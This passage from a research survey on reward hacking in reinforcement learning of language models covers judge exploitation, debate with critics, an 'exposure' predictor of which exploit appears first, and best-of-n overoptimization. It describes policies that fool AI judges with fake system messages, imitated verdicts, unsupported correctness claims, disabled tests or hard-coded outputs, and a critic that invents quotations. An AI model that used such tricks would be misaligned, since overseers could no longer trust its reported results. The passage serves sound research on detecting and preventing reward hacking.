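Wang looked for a better predictor among eight other measurements he could make before training. On the eight cells he had then, the best was the calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with the judge's raw score. Its correlation with the plateau was 0.95 in absolute value, compared with 0.76 for AUC. He then fixed the formula and tested it on three new judges, with the results of those runs hidden until the analysis.

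The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of new judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three. The slope's average error in predicting the plateau was 0.188, compared with 0.095 for AUC. The slope had probably looked better than it was because it mostly reflected the spread of a judge's raw scores, which varies between families. Choosing the best of eight candidates on eight cells also makes a chance success likely. But the test doesn't establish that AUC is a good predictor, since a random ordering of three judges is right one time in six.

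### A check on whether the policy could learn

In Wang's control runs, two per policy with the gold label as the reward, only the larger policy clearly improved. Its accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), while the smaller policy's rose by 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9). So the judges' mistakes can explain why the larger policy failed to improve when trained with the judges, but the smaller one might not have improved noticeably even with a perfect grader.

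Accuracy during training would have been a misleading sign of progress. It rose in 11 of the 12 cells, for example from 51% to 74% for the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The policies sample their training answers at random, while the held-out test uses the most likely next word at every step. In the four rising cells that Wang checked, most of the increase came from the random samples moving closer to the answers that were already most likely under the policy. The same thing happened at first under the gold reward, so this kind of rise is not by itself a sign of exploitation.

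Training against the weakest judges greatly reduced accuracy. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's held-out accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%.

### Is the judge ever behind?

The gap account is mainly about judges weaker than the policy, which Wang barely tested. The judge was at least as large as the policy in 11 of the 12 cells. In the other, the larger policy trained against Qwen3-0.6B, which has 39% as many parameters. But this judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, almost as many as the policy, and its AUC was slightly higher than that of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. Wang's formula still gives it a positive gap of about 0.41.

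With the new judge, exploitation began no earlier than with the Qwen2.5 judge and reached the same depth within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against the gap account, since the plateau of 0.965 with the Qwen2.5 judge left little room for deeper exploitation. The new judge also came from a different model family and used a different prompt format. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge would have been a cleaner comparison, but Wang excluded it in advance because its AUC of 0.58 was below his minimum of 0.60. The minimum ensured that each judge gave a usable reward, but it also excluded the weak judges that the gap account is about.

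Wang also cites earlier work with mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized their reward models about equally. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, sometimes with a sudden jump. Results from two small policies can't rule out such a jump at higher capability.

### A policy that overtakes its judge

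Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained much stronger models. Their policy was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge could reason before giving its verdict and judged every answer eight times. The reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favour.

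The judge itself solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below this and soon surpassed it. With a verifiable reward, which compares the final answer with the known one, the policy reached 77.3%.

With the judge's reward, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's agreement with the gold labels, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), fell steadily. This resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw with learned reward models. In Wang's runs, by contrast, held-out accuracy never clearly improved.

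The policy learned to write comments in its solutions that imitated an approving judge. About 90% of its answers contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did at 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

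The decline in accuracy came after the policy had overtaken the judge, as the gap account predicts. But it also came after more training, which gives any policy more chances to find exploits. Wang's policies typically reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 within 50 steps without getting detectably better at maths, so a policy doesn't need to overtake its judge to exploit it.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Both accounts predict that result, because the judge got worse while the starting policy stayed the same. The study used only one starting policy, so it could not test whether a stronger policy would have exploited the same judge more.

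In one failed remedy, they showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one. The policy exploited the judge faster this way than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The two models were the same in both set-ups, so a gap calculated from how well each model solves problems can't be enough to predict exploitation, because it leaves out what the developer asks the judge to do.

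### What a critic changed

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic, a form of training called debate. The policy writes a solution, a second copy of the policy criticises it, and the judge reads both before deciding whether the final answer is correct. If the judge gives the solution a reward of r, the critic gets 1 − r. Both roles train the same weights. The judge is as weak as before, but it can now use some of the stronger model's ability to find mistakes.

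| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the verifiable reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. Without gold labels, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that needs someone to stop training at the right moment is hard to use.

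With the weakened judge, one critique kept the MCC more stable than no critique did, and adding a rebuttal from the solution's author kept it more stable still. Held-out accuracy was also lowest without a critique and highest with both the critique and the rebuttal. With both, the weakened judge nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone.

Some of this benefit may come from slower training. For stability, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate when training with the critic, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. With the rebuttal, that share falls to about a third. So at the same step, the policy had less training in persuading the judge. Slower training would delay exploitation, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. The difference in peaks is modest and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one.

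The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless the rules restrict the players. They limited critiques to 50–150 words, which stopped the critic from winning almost every time but also left it less room to explain a subtle mistake.

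If a critic always wins, the judge rejects every answer, right or wrong. This error differs from the exploits discussed so far because the false-acceptance mass is zero, but the policy learns nothing, since every solution gets the same reward. Anyone testing a grader that includes a critic must therefore also measure how many right answers the grader rejects.

Even with a word limit, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution's author had misread the problem. The researchers separately trained critics with gold labels. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The stronger model could recognise many mistakes but had difficulty getting the weaker judge to act on them.

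### The experiment that would decide

Together, the two studies support the conclusion that weakening the judge makes exploitation faster or deeper, in both small and much larger models. Choosing a judge that is ahead of the policy is not a sufficient safeguard, since the judge was ahead in all 12 of Wang's cells and still ended up accepting between 47% and 99% of wrong answers. His results also count against the view that the gap alone predicts exploitation when the judge is ahead. Neither study shows what happens when the same judge faces policies that are increasingly far ahead of it, which is the case that matters most for overseeing very capable models.

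To decide between the accounts, researchers could train four policies of different sizes against five judges from the same family. Some judges should be clearly weaker than some policies, so that the gap ranges from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers should measure the judges' skill on one fixed set of answers, so that J doesn't change when the policy does. They should also train each policy with a gold reward, to measure how quickly it learns when the grader makes no mistakes.

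The researchers could then estimate b and c from the formula and check whether c is closer to 0 or to b. They should compare runs at the same number of steps and at the same KL divergence, since larger policies may move further in each step. They should also look for a jump where the policy becomes more capable than the judge. Very weak judges soon accept almost everything, so for them the onset is more informative than the plateau. Wang recommends adding a second task and judges from at least two new model families, with at least three sizes from each, which would show whether the answer holds beyond one set of models.

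Small models make this practical. In Wang's study, four runs of a new cell with the smaller policy took a total of 2.5 to 4.4 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020. At that rate, twenty cells with eight runs each would take about 100 to 180 hours, though larger policies would take longer.

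## How often a policy reaches a flaw

Comparing judges can suggest how deeply a policy will exploit each one, but not which mistake the policy will reach first during training. That also depends on which outputs the policy tends to produce. Exposure accounts for both the grader's mistakes and the policy's tendencies.

### Counting rewarded exploits

Training can directly reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the grader accepts it. Suppose the policy writes N outputs in each training step, a share p of them are wrong answers that follow some pattern, and the grader accepts a share f of those. The policy then produces N · p outputs with the pattern per step on average, and the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

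N · p · f

Here p is the propensity, f is the grader's false-positive rate (FPR) on the pattern, and p · f is the exposure. If we sort all wrong answers into non-overlapping patterns, the exposures of those patterns add up to the policy's false-acceptance mass.

For example, take a policy that writes 256 outputs per step and has two bad habits:

| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Rewarded exploits per step |
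|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming without proof that the answer is correct | 4% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Writing gibberish | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The policy collects rewards more than four times as fast from its unproven claims as from gibberish, so it should learn to exploit the grader's acceptance of unproven claims first. Someone who tests only the grader would see gibberish as the more serious flaw.

### Fourteen patterns at three doses

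*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests this prediction on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The only reward came from an AI judge that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The researchers chose 14 families of junk answers that can fool such judges. These include stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness, opening phrases with no solution after them, and text that imitates a system message or the judge's own verdict.

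The original policy almost never writes such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 samples belonged to any of the families, so even a judge that accepted all of them would reward fewer than 0.03 exploits per step. The researchers therefore raised the propensities artificially. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with junk. They split the families into three groups and made three starting policies, so that each group received each dose once, an arrangement called a Latin square:

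| Share of fine-tuning examples per family | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Starting policy 2 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Starting policy 3 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Without this design, the policy might happen to favour the same patterns as the judge, and nobody could tell which of the two rates mattered.

Before training, the researchers estimated each propensity from 4,000 samples. They estimated each FPR by giving the judge one typical answer from the family for each of 471 problems. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step. There were 36 main runs. In the 24 core runs, the three policies trained against four judges on either hard or easy prompts. Nine more runs used three other judges and only hard prompts, and three control runs used policies without any junk in their fine-tuning data.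 A family counted as exploited once its share of accepted wrong answers in regular tests had risen by at least five percentage points twice in a row.

### Which pattern came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure was highest for the pattern the policy exploited first. It also shows each measure's AUC for distinguishing exploited from unexploited patterns.

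| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUC in the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity. FPR alone still had a high AUC, probably because the judges never accepted many of the patterns, which made those easy to rule out. Accuracy did worse than chance, but it gives all 14 patterns the same score for any one judge, so it could only distinguish between judges.

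Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, as we would expect if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. The patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they counted as exploited. In the earlier example, the fitted line gives a starting point of about step 89 for the unproven claims and step 412 for the gibberish, which is after a 300-step run ends.

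These results support using both rates, but they don't prove that multiplying them is exactly right. Giving propensity anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of FPR also ranks all 12 winners first. The runs share only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Higher doses led to more exploitation in the core runs, from none of 112 combinations of run and family at 0.3% to two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, but this trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

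### Tests in which the two rates disagree

The researchers then ran six tests with much less junk, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Each starting policy learned two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with either FPR alone or propensity alone. Here are two of the runs, both with the same judge:

| Run and pattern | Propensity | FPR | Rewarded exploits per step | Exploited first? |
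|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: appeal to its own authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Run 1: unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Run 2: unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Run 2: fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The judge accepted unsupported explanations 90% of the time in both runs, but the policy exploited this flaw before any others only in the second run. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six tests. Exploitation began within the predicted range of steps each time, but earlier than the central estimate because these policies' rewards grew faster than in the main runs.

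In four other runs, the researchers masked one pattern by making the grader always reject it, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while FPR alone predicted it in none. In the two runs that masked the pattern the policy would have exploited first, exploitation of another pattern began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

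Exposure can also explain why, in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a policy exploited a more accurate verifier but not the less accurate model that the verifier came from. The new study trained the same starting policies against both verifiers. On hard prompts, the policies exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The two verifiers had accepted empty symbols at similar rates overall, but the more accurate verifier accepted the most common of these answers 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the other. Training reinforces the specific strings that the policy writes, so an average acceptance rate over a family of answers can hide differences that affect whether the policy learns to exploit a verifier.

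### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

None of the 12 core runs on easy prompts led to exploitation, while seven of the 12 matching runs on hard prompts did. On easy prompts, some exploit patterns didn't spread even though they started with up to 9.4 rewarded exploits per step. The judges accepted the same share of junk on both sets, so they were not more lenient on the hard prompts.

The difference probably comes from how GRPO compares answers. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, their mean reward is q and their standard deviation is √[8q(1 − q)/7]. (The 7 appears because this version of GRPO divides by 7 instead of 8 when it calculates the variance.) The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

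(1 − q) / √[8q(1 − q)/7] = √[7(1 − q)/(8q)]

Early in training, q was about 0.2 on hard prompts, which gives an advantage of 1.87, and about 0.64 on easy prompts, which gives an advantage of 0.70. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.7 times as much influence on hard prompts, where fewer other answers were accepted.

Rejected copies of the same pattern push in the other direction. Averaging over both outcomes, a pattern with false-positive rate f has an expected advantage of

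(f − q) / √[8q(1 − q)/7]

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. A pattern with an FPR of 50% has an expected advantage of +0.70 at q = 0.2 but −0.27 at q = 0.64. Training reinforces it on hard prompts and suppresses it on easy ones.

Replacing exposure with the product of propensity and this expected advantage raises the AUC in the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. With this measure, the ranking in the example with 4% and 30% depends on how many answers the judge accepts overall. If it accepts more than about 25%, gibberish scores higher than the unproven claims, even though its exposure is still much lower. The one failed prediction in the masking test had a similar cause. The pattern with the higher exposure had an FPR of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern gained almost nothing.

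The hard and easy prompts also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. Results from CATCH, a coding testbed that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites, link the start of hacking to the policy's initial propensity and to how hard it is to earn a reward. Difficulty can also raise that propensity. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles with built-in loopholes, and most models cheated more as the puzzles became harder, even without any training on the puzzles.

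### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which pattern the policy will exploit first but not necessarily which one it will end up exploiting. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern became exploited 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's starting exposure was low, at 0.9 to 1.5 rewarded exploits per step, but the judge accepted it more often than the first.

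The expected advantage explains the reversal. Suppose the judge at first accepts 20% of all answers, 61% of answers with pattern A and 90% of those with pattern B. Both patterns have a positive advantage, but A is rewarded more often because the policy writes it more often. Once A fills most groups, the average acceptance rate rises towards 61%, so A's advantage falls to almost zero. B still has an advantage, but training can reinforce it only if the policy hasn't stopped writing it. In one run, the policy had stopped writing the high-FPR pattern, and the first pattern stayed dominant.

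A developer who stops training early should therefore worry most about patterns with high exposure. In a longer run, the patterns that the grader accepts most often become more dangerous, even if they start out fairly rare.

### When training raises the propensity

Propensity can increase before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program. A model could cheat by changing the puzzle or the test that checked its solution. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went directly into reinforcement learning.

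The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were cheats. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but several learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One eventually cheated on over 96% of problems, while another of similar size never learned to. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of examples, models started cheating earlier when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning examples were cheats than when 5% were.

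The fine-tuning data may also have determined how the models cheated. A model fine-tuned on these examples disabled the test, whereas one trained only with reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target number. The grader accepted both tricks, so a difference in FPR can't explain why the models cheated differently. The models also differed in size, which leaves some doubt about the cause.

Rewards for correct answers can raise the propensity as well. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for this, assuming idealised training and a verifier that accepts every correct answer. Let w be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let u_C, u_E and u_R be the directions of change in the policy's weights that make correct answers, exploits and rejected answers more likely. The share w grows when

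(u_E − u_C) · (u_C − u_R) + w · ‖u_E − u_C‖² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive if favouring correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. The second comes from rewards for exploits. When exploits are very rare, w is close to zero and leakage can determine the result. For example, rewarding confident correct solutions might also make the policy more confident when it is wrong. A pattern with almost no exposure can then become common enough for the grader's mistaken rewards to become the main influence.

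*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. In its testbed, CHERRL, an AI judge scored answers against a list of criteria, and the researchers added a bonus for one irrelevant feature. On an instruction-following task, they compared when exploitation began with how closely the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. They measured this association with an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common among good answers than bad ones.

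| Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Features associated with good answers may spread because training rewards those answers for other reasons. But the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is, and the experiment didn't hold propensity fixed, so differences in exposure could also explain part of the delay. Two of the eight combinations of task and feature never led to exploitation. The researchers suspect the policy produced those features too rarely, but did not test this.

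### Exploits that take more work

Exposure counts finished exploits, so a policy that often attempts a complicated trick but rarely completes it has a low propensity. In CHERRL, the policy produced the required format in only 66% of trials when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format also spread much more slowly once exploitation had begun. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, even when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

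*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports a similar delay. The researchers put the rewarded answer in the prompt as a hint, then made the hint harder to use by replacing a number such as 12 with the calculation 3 × 3 + 3. Policies took longer to learn to use the harder hints but still ended up with nearly the full reward. Making an exploit more complicated may therefore protect only short training runs.

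### Predicting onset across training runs

When comparing different policies, exposure does not reliably predict which will cheat on a large scale sooner. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded the first step at which at least half of a policy's outputs were hacks, in 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. In most of them, the policy could write its own test function and earn the full reward by passing it. Some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach the halfway point than policies that hacked less often.

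This doesn't contradict the 12 successful predictions, which compared patterns within a single run, where all patterns share the same policy, prompts and learning rate. These can differ between runs, and Deng and colleagues found that each affects the timing. Writing more answers per prompt made hacking appear earlier, as N · p · f predicts. Presenting easy prompts first also made it appear earlier than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that, with easy prompts first, correct answers become too rare late in training to compete with the hacks.

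Exposure does not easily explain a second loophole, in which the grader accepted any program that passed the examples shown in the prompt. At first, genuine but incorrect solutions often passed and programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This is probably because hard-coding works on almost any problem, while a faulty algorithm that happens to fit one problem's examples doesn't help with the next. Exposure doesn't measure how well a pattern transfers between prompts.

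Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that also estimates how a reward on one prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking under eight training recipes. The average error in the median starting step was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of each recipe as the prediction. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold. Excluding that recipe raises the simulator's average error to about 13%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model about 49, so the method saves computing power only if a developer wants to compare several recipes.

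### Rare and unlisted exploits

A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still have a propensity of up to about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. If the policy produces 256 outputs per step and the grader always accepts the pattern, this allows about 0.19 rewarded exploits per step. Over 300 steps, the policy would collect at most 58 rewards on average, well below the 234 or more that patterns needed in the main runs. Over 3,000 steps, it could collect 580. Longer runs may therefore need larger samples to show that a pattern is too rare to matter.

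EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model produces rare exploits without needing as many samples. It started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, measured how often an exploit followed, and multiplied that rate by the probability that the model would write the opening itself. For example, an opening that the model would write one time in a million, and that leads to an exploit half the time, adds one in two million to the estimated probability of an exploit. Early in training, the estimates were too low by factors of several hundred to 100,000. Most early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning, which these openings did not cover.

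The trend in the estimates was more useful, perfectly separating exploits that later became common from those that didn't. But the task was mostly to distinguish a model fine-tuned on exploits from models fine-tuned on other data, which is much easier than predicting what reinforcement learning will find. Propensities can also vary between model families. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack during reinforcement learning unless prompted to look for hacks.

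Any calculation of exposure also depends on which patterns researchers list and how they group outputs. The 14 families would not include the fluent but wrong calculations that judges accepted in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, because the detectors treated any answer with real mathematical work as an honest attempt. If researchers split the unproven claims from the earlier example into eight equally common phrasings, each would earn only about 0.4 rewards per step, less than gibberish. This would understate the danger, because rewarding one phrasing would probably make the other seven more common too.

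The main evidence for exposure comes from one small policy with artificially raised propensities. Without the added junk, the same policy exploited none of these patterns in 300 steps. So it is untested whether exposure predicts the first exploit when a policy's propensities arise naturally. Larger policies may also find exploits outside the 14 families.

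## Best-of-n curves

Researchers can also use best-of-n sampling to look for exploits without listing patterns in advance, raising any propensities or training the policy. This method keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, so a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it scores too highly by mistake. A best-of-n curve shows how the kept output changes as n grows, so a single experiment can measure exploitability at many values of n.

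### One pool for every n

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a large pool of N outputs from the policy for each prompt.
2. Score every output with the grader.
3. Label the outputs with the gold standard.
4. For each n, calculate the kept output's average grader score, its average gold score and how often it is wrong but accepted. Average these over the prompts and plot them against n.

It would be wasteful to draw a new set of outputs for each n. Gao and colleagues used an estimator from Nakano and colleagues' earlier work on WebGPT, which averages over every possible subset of n outputs from the pool. Sort the pool from the lowest grader score to the highest. The output in position i is the best of a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. The probability that best-of-n keeps this output is therefore

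wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each output's gold score by its wᵢ and adding the results gives the average gold score for that n.

For example, suppose a pool has five answers with grader scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The grader accepts anything above 0.5, and only the answers with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 are right. For n = 2, the five probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The whole curve is:

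| n | Average grader score | Kept answer is right | Kept answer is wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |

The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches N, because it depends on only a few outputs per prompt. In the last row it depends on a single answer. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest n of interest.

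Gold labels are often the most expensive part of measuring the curve, but large values of n don't require labelling the whole pool of N outputs. If n is a tenth of N, the kept output is among the pool's 50 highest-scoring outputs about 99.5% of the time. Labelling those 50 and a small random sample of the rest would cover both ends of the curve.

The grader also has to give fine-grained scores. If it only accepts or rejects, accepted outputs tie, so increasing n makes no difference once at least one output is accepted. For the Start policy from the earlier examples, the false-acceptance mass would rise from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.167 at n = 4 and never exceed 0.172.

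### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n sampling acts like a new policy, so we can calculate its KL divergence from the starting one. The usual formula, in nats, is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The derivation uses each output's rank u, the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower. The rank of a random output is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the kept output, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

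The derivation assumes that outputs never repeat and scores never tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for real models the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Always choosing the better one gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The true divergence can't exceed that, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

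If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is usually negligible for long answers. With n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, it is at most 0.002 nats. For one-word answers, which repeat often, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that also uses the probability of the kept output. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. The conjecture is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

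### A rare exploit

Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of a policy's outputs and outscores everything else. Best-of-n keeps it whenever it appears at least once among the n outputs, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. An exploit with a slightly lower score behaves very differently. The last column shows what happens if 1% of the policy's outputs score higher than the exploit:

| n | Exploit outscores everything | 1% of outputs score higher |
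|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% |

A grader that looks safe at n = 16 can therefore fail most of the time at n = 1,000. The second exploit is almost never selected at n = 1,000 because the samples nearly always include a higher-scoring answer. It can still do harm in training, where an exploit only has to score better than the average answer to the same prompt.

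Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as common as it was under the original policy. In the experiment on junk answers, the original policy wrote one about once in 9,200 samples. Even if a judge scored these answers above everything else, best-of-16 would select one about 0.2% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 10%.

### The original scaling laws

Researchers had often observed overoptimization before Gao and colleagues measured it carefully in 2022. They used a gold reward model to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

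With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope of the gold score, and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 147. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

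Gao and colleagues associate each coefficient with a different kind of error. If a grader's score is the gold score plus independent noise, selecting outputs with high scores also selects for high noise. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the grader's score is an increase in the gold score. This kind of error, which mostly affects α, makes the gold score rise more slowly but can't make it fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore β, mainly to outputs unlike those the grader was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but a grader that learned to reward length will keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

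β decreased smoothly as the reward models got larger, so the researchers could predict the peak for different sizes. They also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They had chosen it using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can fall and then rise again as n grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small reward model scored highest at n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the top answer was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A curve for only a few prompts could easily show a false turning point.

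### How much data the grader learned from

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons were harder to exploit, but they found no simple formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest gold score selection can reach grows roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

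In their theoretical model, the gold scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy with a divergence budget of K can then gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K arises because the maximum of a normal sample grows slowly with sample size. The limit from M comes from the training data, since M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in this model, provide no information about any others. Once K exceeds the second term, stronger selection brings no further gain.

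Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores. The team trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from the larger reward model, calculated the best-of-n curves with the subset estimator, and recorded the height of each peak.

At the smallest reward model size, 0.6 billion parameters, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, ln M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. These fits clearly rule out fast growth, but they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M at this size. The two larger sizes favoured √(ln M) more clearly. When the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%, and ln M did slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest size.

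Under either formula, extra data raises the peak slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The safe amount of selection can grow faster. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM). For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many samples. However, the gain they prove achievable depends on ln(p√(2M)), which supports only about three times as many.

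The main consequence for exploitability is that a turning point measured with one version of a grader doesn't apply to a version trained on more or less data. The formula predicts only the height of the peak, not how quickly the gold score falls afterwards or how many of the selected outputs are exploits.

### From a curve to a number

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right and 0.1% are wrong answers that exploit the grader and outscore everything else. The grader rejects the other wrong answers and scores them below the right ones.

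| n | Divergence by the formula | Kept answer is right | Kept answer is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1.09 | 99.1% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
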